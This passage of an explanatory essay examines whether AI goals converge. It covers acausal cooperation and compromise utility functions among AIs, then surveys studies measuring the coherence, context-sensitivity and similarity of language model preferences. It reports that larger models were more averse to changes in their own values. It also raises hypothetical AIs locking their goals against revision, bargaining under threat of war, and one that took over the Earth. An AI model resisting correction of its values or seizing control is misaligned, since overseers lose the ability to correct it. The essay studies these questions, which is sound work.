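These bargains require contact, but Oesterheld (2017) argues in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* that agents can compromise without any. He adapts a game from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people who reason alike each receive a letter and can't communicate. Anyone who replies "C" adds $2 to the payoff of each of the others, and anyone who replies "D" adds $5 to their own. Whatever the others do, a person gets more by replying "D". But they get only $5 each if they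 all reply "D", and $38 each if they all reply "C". Since they think alike, someone who chooses "C" can expect the others to choose it too. Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality.

If the universe is large enough, it probably contains many agents who reason alike but want different things. A stamp maximizer here could make some paperclips when this barely reduces its stamp output, and take its choice as evidence that paperclip maximizers elsewhere are making stamps. Oesterheld argues that to get the full benefit of this cooperation, all these agents should maximize the same impartially weighted sum of their utility functions.

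He argues that favouring one's own goal wastes opportunities. Suppose each of two agents can either gain 10 for itself or give the other 11. If both give, both get 11. If each values the other's utility at 80% of its own, giving 11 is worth 8.8 to it, so both keep the 10.

The proposal assumes that the distant agents exist and that their decisions are correlated despite their different goals. The agents must treat that correlation as a reason to act, which causal decision theory rules out because it counts only the effects of a choice. They must also care about what happens in places they can't reach, and be able to work out what the others want and help them without giving up too much. Oesterheld often assumes that the correlation is perfect, and says he has no formal proof that biased weights always waste gains.

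Treutlein (2023) shows in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* that cooperating agents must all maximize the same weighted sum of their utility functions to reach a Pareto optimal outcome.

The agents still have to arrive at the same weights without communicating. One simple method is to rescale every utility function so that its worst outcome is 0 and its best is 1. Oesterheld objects that some agents would have no reason to accept this. One agent might care almost entirely about something that is hardly ever possible, while another divides all outcomes into good and bad and can usually make a good one more likely. The method would then nearly always serve the second agent. Similarly, a millionaire who gave a beggar's wishes the same weight as her own would spend half her resources on them and get little back.

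Oesterheld would prefer weights that give every party the same expected gain, but he leaves open how to measure that gain. Treutlein argues against choosing a compromise by rescaling and thinks the Nash bargaining solution could be a natural point of agreement. He also finds that this solution is sometimes unstable, because a subset of the agents can do better by leaving the deal. Distant agents might therefore form several groups with different compromise functions.

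The proposal also changes what an agent does more than what it ultimately wants. The stamp maximizer acts on the compromise function because it expects that doing so will lead to more stamps elsewhere. If it stopped believing in the correlation, it would go back to making only stamps.

### Whether a compromise counts as convergence

A compromise function can be complicated. If a thousand AIs merged, each with a simple and unrelated goal, a full description of their joint function would have to include all thousand goals and their weights. Merging preserves this detail, which the crowd of equals would discard. Miller and colleagues point out that a paperclip maximizer puts less weight on paperclips because another agent is starting to put some weight on them.

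For the same reason, the result depends on where the minds started. If the stamp maximizer had never existed, the joint function would not include stamps. Two alliances would have different functions if they had different members, or if they had the same members with a different balance of power among them.

The order of events can also matter. In an example from Miller and colleagues, a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer form an alliance, and each comes to value both products equally. They then meet a powerful AI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its goal. Both agree, because peace will allow so many more thumbtacks that they prefer it even if no paperclips remain. The original paperclip maximizer has agreed to two changes, each of which it judged an improvement at the time, and now wants to rid the universe of paperclips. If it had met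 the powerful AI before the alliance, it would have had no interest in thumbtacks and might have refused.

The AI could have protected itself by making its new goal forbid any later change that its original goal would reject. But a partner also wants to know that the AI's new concern for thumbtacks will last, and will trust the AI less if the original goal makes that concern easier to erase.

All minds would share a single joint utility function only if every one of them joined the same deal on the same terms. Weak minds may have nothing to offer, and a mind with no equals has little reason to share. Miller and colleagues mention that an AI that took over the Earth might still treat life here well if it expected to meet its equals later, elsewhere in the universe, and wanted them to trust it.

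## What has been measured in language models

Unlike paperclip maximizers, language models exist, so researchers can give them choices. A language model learns in two main stages. In pre-training, it learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of text. In post-training, its developers train it to be an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions.

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reported that more capable language models had more coherent preferences and that their preferences were more alike. Both findings appear to support terminal convergence, but experiments from 2026 have made them harder to interpret.

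### From choices to utilities

Mazeika and colleagues compiled 500 short descriptions of outcomes. In some, the model receives a kayak or becomes a fry cook at McDonald's. In others, global poverty falls by 10% or an asteroid devastates the Earth. They showed each of 23 models two outcomes at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times, and swapped the order of the options because some models favour one letter. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they tested only some of them, using a program that kept picking pairs that had similar estimated utilities and had rarely come up before.

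A language model may choose a horse over a kayak most of the time but not always. Mazeika and colleagues handle this with a Thurstonian model, a statistical method that treats each outcome's utility as a random draw from a bell curve. Each curve has a mean, μ, and a standard deviation, σ, which measures how much the utility varies. The probability of choosing x over y is

Φ((μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) / √(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²)),

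where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z.

Suppose the horse has a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and the kayak has a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.4. The means differ by 0.5, and √(0.09 + 0.16) is also 0.5, so the language model should choose the horse with probability Φ(1), or about 84%. The fitting procedure adjusts the means and standard deviations to reproduce all the observed choices as closely as possible.

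Mazeika and colleagues inferred a language model's utilities from how consistently it chooses one thing over another, whereas the commuter's utilities came from the gambles she would accept. A larger gap between two of the model's utilities therefore means a more consistent choice. This gap may not match the one that gambles would give, so they had to test separately whether their utilities also predict choices between lotteries.

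### How coherent the choices are

Mazeika and colleagues found circular preferences in less than 1% of sets of three outcomes in the largest models, whereas random choices would produce them in a quarter of sets. The fitted utilities also predicted new choices more accurately in larger models, as did a simple formula applied to a model's internal activity. The formula's accuracy suggests that the ranking exists in some form inside the model.

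The utilities of more capable models also fit expected utility more closely. The researchers asked about lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100, and compared the utility of each lottery with the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by probability. The difference shrank as models scored higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The same trend appeared when the models had to judge the probabilities themselves. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election came close to the average utility of the individual candidates winning.

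Mazeika and colleagues then asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire at a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. That is far better than chance if there are many paintings, but the utilities still don't explain many of the answers.

The researchers' evidence for completeness is weaker than their evidence against circular preferences. GPT-4o answered "A" whether they listed $3,000 or a car first. It always chose the money when they raised the sum to $10,000 and the car when they lowered it to $1,000. They conclude that always answering "A" indicates indifference, and they count such answers as a 50–50 split.

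But someone with a preferential gap, like Thornley's owner of the egg and the album, might answer the same way. Adding a small bonus to the $3,000 would help distinguish a gap from indifference, as the extra dollar did for the egg. Counting "always A" as 50–50 instead gives the money and the car roughly equal utilities, which assumes there is no gap.

One trend goes against coherence. Mazeika and colleagues offered models $1,000 now or some other sum in one to 60 months. As models became more capable, their choices fitted an exponential discount curve less well and a hyperbolic one better. Each month of delay reduces a payment's value by the same proportion on an exponential curve, but by a larger proportion in the early months on a hyperbolic one. A hyperbolic discounter might prefer $1,000 now to $1,100 next month, but prefer $1,100 in 13 months to $1,000 in 12. If so, she will switch to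 the $1,000 a year later, even though the offer hasn't changed.

Hyperbolic discounting can be reasonable when it is uncertain whether a payment will arrive, but Omohundro's self-correcting machine would not be expected to settle on it. People also tend to discount hyperbolically, so the models may have learned it from human writing.

### A harder test

Fitting a utility function to a fixed list of choices is fairly easy. In *Incoherent Values*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether a model's preferences extend to new cases. If a model prefers one outcome to another, it should still prefer the first when whatever makes that outcome attractive becomes stronger.

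The researchers took outcomes from the earlier study and turned each into a ladder of seven steps, from least to most desirable, with the original in the middle. A ladder about a generator, for example, could run from a poor one to an excellent one. A language model wrote the ladders, and people revised some of them. A second language model then checked whether the steps were in a clear order, and 100 of the 146 ladders passed.

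The researchers then compared every step with 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each. Each combination of a ladder and a statement therefore has seven win rates, one per step. If the model is coherent, the win rate should never fall as the steps improve. Win rates of 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75% and 90% pass, but if the fifth were 45%, the whole combination would fail. The score, which Ajayi and colleagues call strict monotonicity, is the share of the 3,000 combinations that pass.

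They tested several models both with and without reasoning, which here means letting the model write out its thinking before it answers:

| Model | Score without reasoning | Score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

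GPT-5.4 is the largest of the three models in its family, but Mini scored higher both with and without reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, scored 60.0% without reasoning, slightly more than GPT-5.4 scored with it. Reasoning helped all three GPT-5.4 models a good deal, but GLM-4.5 did worse with it.

When Ajayi and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 two steps from the same ladder, it picked the better one 99% of the time, even without reasoning. Its choices stopped following that order only when it compared each step with something else, so the failures don't come from confusion about which step is better.

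The test is strict because a single dip on a ladder counts as failure. If each of the six moves up a ladder had the same independent chance of avoiding a dip, GPT-5.4's 41.3% pass rate would correspond to a chance of about 86% per move. The models clearly respond to the ladders, since knowing the step helped to predict new choices on about 95% of ladders.

The test is also lenient in that a model passes if it always chooses the unrelated statement, because its win rate then never falls. Ajayi and colleagues note that Opus 4.6's average win rates hardly changed from step to step, which may have helped it get the highest score. The scores are therefore a rough guide to which model is most coherent, but they are evidence against coherence rising steadily with size.

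The two studies can be reconciled. Three outcomes drawn at random from a list of kayaks, asteroids and poverty rates will usually be far apart in value, so a model can rank them without much precision. Neighbouring steps on a ladder are close in value, so small inconsistencies show up. Large language models seem to rank outcomes fairly coherently when the differences in value are large, and much less coherently when they are small. The small differences matter more for the claim that minds converge on a *complicated* utility function, because they contain most of the function's detail.

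### The same choice in different settings

Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of GPT-4o and its smaller version changed little when they translated the questions into other languages, added typing errors or put unrelated programming text in front. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, made a bigger change by presenting the same choice while a model was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. They compared these four settings with a neutral one that had no task.

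Five models were asked about every pair of 50 outcomes, 20 times in each setting. A model's overall ranking barely changed between settings, with an average correlation of 0.96 between its rankings in two settings, where 1 means identical. But for the average model, about 61% of the outcomes changed rank between at least two settings by more than chance would explain.

The rates at which models trade one thing for another changed more between settings. Mazeika and colleagues had reported such rates as facts about a model, for example that GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives. Trhlik and colleagues calculated the rates by setting the utility of "no change" to zero and dividing one outcome's utility by another's. For a typical pair of outcomes, the largest ratio across the five settings was 2.47 times the smallest. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay,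 it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other three settings.

A defender of stable preferences could argue that a model writing a school essay is working out what such an essay would say, which tells us little about the model's own preferences. Trhlik and colleagues accept that their experiment can't separate a change in preferences from a change in what the model thinks the user expects. The same doubt applies to the neutral setting, since a model also infers expectations from a bare question. The neutral rankings differed from the rest more than those of any other setting except Reddit.

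We could still describe each model as maximizing one function if we treated "a life saved while writing an essay" and "a life saved while writing a script" as different outcomes. Like Armstrong's function over whole histories, this function would fit any behavior, so it couldn't predict what a model would do in a setting that nobody had tried. Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to its setting and Llama-3.1-8B the least. Five models are too few to establish a trend, but we would expect the opposite if capability made a model apply one set of values everywhere.

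### Preferences that don't motivate

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether seven language models would act to get what they prefer. They first fitted utilities to each model's choices among policies and among lives saved in different countries, religions and animal species. On average, these utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting.

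They then told each model that it was in a writing competition and that a sponsor would fund an outcome if its entry won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. The models wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. A panel of three other language models judged the entries without knowing what the sponsor had promised.

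Entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons that had a winner (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), which is indistinguishable from chance. Larger differences in utility didn't raise the win rate, and entries written to save 1,000 people were no better than entries written with nothing at stake.

Zhou and Ackerman also checked that the models could write better entries and that the judges could detect the improvement. When they urged a model to try hard, its entry won 76.8% of the time. When they told a model that the sponsor would fund something harmful, its entry won only 40.5% of the time against one with no stated consequence. The sponsor's stated plans therefore affected the models' writing and sometimes made it worse. This reaction probably comes from post-training, since developers train models to avoid helping with harm.

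The models may not have believed the sponsor's offer, or post-training may have taught them to write equally well for any harmless cause. Cost kept Zhou and Ackerman from testing the most advanced models. They also cite work by Katarina Slama and colleagues in which a model's preferences did predict its donation advice and its refusals. Still, this evidence suggests that a ranking can predict nearly all of a model's answers to a questionnaire without being a set of final goals. An expected-utility maximizer would have written better if it believed the offer and was able to.

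Asking models for their reasons doesn't settle what drives their choices either. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between options with four graded attributes, such as drugs that differed in efficacy and safety. A simple formula fitted to earlier choices predicted about 80% of new ones. But the attribute the models said had mattered most matched the one identified by the formula only 61% of the time. Some of the mismatch may come from errors in the formula. Even so, two models that make the same choice and give the same reason could still be weighing the attributes differently.

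### How alike the models are

Mazeika and colleagues measured convergence by calculating the cosine similarity between the utilities of every pair of models. Similarity rose with capability, across models from different developers. They also compared each model with the four models closest to it in exam score, and found that the spread in utilities within these groups shrank as scores rose.

Cosine similarity, unlike correlation, depends on where the zero point of each model's utility scale is, and a Thurstonian fit sets that point arbitrarily. Shifting each model's utilities to average zero before comparing them would remove the problem. The researchers don't say whether they did this, which makes the numbers harder to trust, but they call the results correlations and their utilities lie roughly between −3 and 3, so a large offset is unlikely.

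A more serious problem is that weaker models answer more erratically, and random error hides similarity. Suppose the underlying preferences of two models always have a correlation of 0.9. If error accounts for half the variation in each model's measured utilities, the measured correlation will be only 0.45. If error accounts for only a tenth of the variation in better models, it will be 0.81. The models would appear to converge even though only the consistency of their answers had changed. To rule this out, the researchers could have measured each model twice and used its similarity to itself as a ceiling for its measured similarity to other models.

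The choice of outcomes also affects how much agreement a study finds. Almost anyone would prefer a free kayak to an asteroid impact, and a list with many such contrasts will make most competent respondents look alike. Trhlik and colleagues found that a model's rankings of all 50 outcomes were usually nearly identical in two settings, but for the outcomes about human life alone, the correlation fell as low as 0.42 in one model.

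Politics is a better test because people disagree about it, so similar answers are hard to attribute to easy questions. Mazeika and colleagues elicited language models' preferences over 150 US policy proposals and, for comparison, had a model answer as various politicians. Most of the models' own answers fell close together, on the political left.

Some differences between developers remain. An earlier audit of GPT-4o mini found that it favoured rich, Western countries. Trhlik and colleagues asked models questions such as which country has "better vibes", and found that the French model Mistral Small 4, the Chinese model Qwen3 and the American model Claude Sonnet 4.6 all leaned towards the Global South. Even if such differences disappeared and the similarity came close to 1, two models could still prefer different outcomes, as in the example with utilities of 10, 9.9 and 1.

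### Why they might be alike

Mazeika and colleagues suggest that models converge because developers pre-train them on overlapping text. They didn't test this hypothesis, but some other findings fit it, including human-like discounting. Trhlik and colleagues also found that all five models ranked countries of the Global South higher when writing a video script than when they had no task. We would expect this shift if the models were all trained on much the same video scripts.

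Ajayi and colleagues also report that models were most consistent about life and species, and least consistent about religion and personal freedom, on which human writers disagree more. Only four ladders were about life and species, three about personal freedom and one about religion, which is too few for this pattern to be good evidence for the influence of text.

They also tested a version of GLM-4.5 that had only been pre-trained. Knowing the step on a ladder helped predict its choices on 99 of the 100 ladders, so pre-training on text alone seems to give a model considerable evaluative structure. Its strict score was 10.1%, against 79.5% for the finished model without reasoning. Post-training may have made the choices more orderly, but they scored this version from its internal probabilities instead of its answers, which probably made small dips more visible.

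Similar post-training could also explain the similarity. Most of the experiments by Mazeika and colleagues used chat models, whose developers all wanted something helpful, polite and safe to release. The best evidence that post-training matters comes from an experiment in which one model, Llama 3.3 70B, simulated different politicians. Its utilities as Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but at only 0.13 with its utilities as Donald Trump.

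The model had learned from the same text and had the same capability in every case, so neither factor fixes a single set of preferences. Something else must determine which preferences a model expresses when nobody asks it to play a part, and post-training is the obvious candidate.

Mazeika and colleagues also showed that developers can deliberately change a model's preferences. They simulated an assembly of American citizens and trained a small model on about 10,000 of its choices. The model's agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. If several developers trained their models towards similar targets, the models would become more alike because of that training rather than through any discovery.

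Mazeika and colleagues found that the appeal of non-coercive power didn't change with capability, while the appeal of coercive power fell. This also points to post-training, because more capable models should like power more if capability by itself led models to value useful means. However, larger models were more averse to future changes in their own values, which fits Omohundro's drives better.

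Models can also learn from one another. Developers often train a small model to imitate a larger one, which is called distillation, and Ajayi and colleagues suspect that this may explain why GPT-5.4 Mini was more coherent than GPT-5.4. If several companies trained their models on one popular model's answers, its preferences could spread without anyone choosing them. We would then expect each model to resemble its teacher more than it resembles other models of equal capability. None of these experiments tested this.

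A further explanation draws on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which says that models' internal representations of the world become more alike as the models grow, because they are all modelling the same reality. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the evidence for it and two recent challenges. In the first, Usama and Chang compared the internal states of different models on a scale where 1 means the same structure, and found a similarity of 0.875 just before the models committed to an answer and 0.274 afterwards. In the second, the match between models of different kinds of data, such as images and text, weakened when researchers tested it on millions of items.

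Mazeika and colleagues suggest that models' evaluations may converge as their descriptions of the world do. The analogy is weaker than it sounds, because knowing what someone values is different from valuing it. Two models that predict the world well must give the same answers about where Paris is and what people value, since both are matters of fact. But Llama 3.3 70B could evidently predict both Sanders and Trump well enough to answer as either.

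The remaining possibility is that capability itself makes final goals more alike, as terminal convergence requires. This could explain why similarity rises with exam scores, but so could each of the other possibilities, because more capable models have usually also learned from more text and had more careful post-training.

### A test that would tell them apart

To separate these explanations, researchers would have to vary training and capability independently. They could train models from scratch on two bodies of text that teach the same facts but express different values. They would have to rewrite the text so that people in one version mostly enjoy sweet food, company and surprises, and people in the other mostly enjoy bitter food, solitude and routine. Using different authors wouldn't be enough, because people who have never read each other still like many of the same things.

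They would then train models of several sizes on each version and compare their utilities. Suppose small models have a similarity of 0.9 if they learned from the same version and 0.3 if they learned from different ones. If capability makes goals converge, the 0.3 should rise towards 0.9 as the models improve. If the similarity comes from shared text, the 0.3 should stay low, and might fall as each model learns its own version better. Giving half the models in each group one kind of post-training and the other half a different kind would show how much that stage contributes.

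The comparison should use several settings and many outcomes that are close in value, and it should report how consistent each model is with itself. It should also include a measure of effort like Zhou and Ackerman's, since models that give similar answers on a questionnaire may still have different goals.

This would be expensive for large models, and it could easily miss an effect that appeared only at very high capability. Repeating the original measurement would be cheaper. Mazeika and colleagues used models from 2024 and earlier, and the main experiments on newer models mostly compare each model's choices with its own other choices. But if newer models are even more alike, that alone wouldn't favour capability as the cause, because their training has probably become more alike too.
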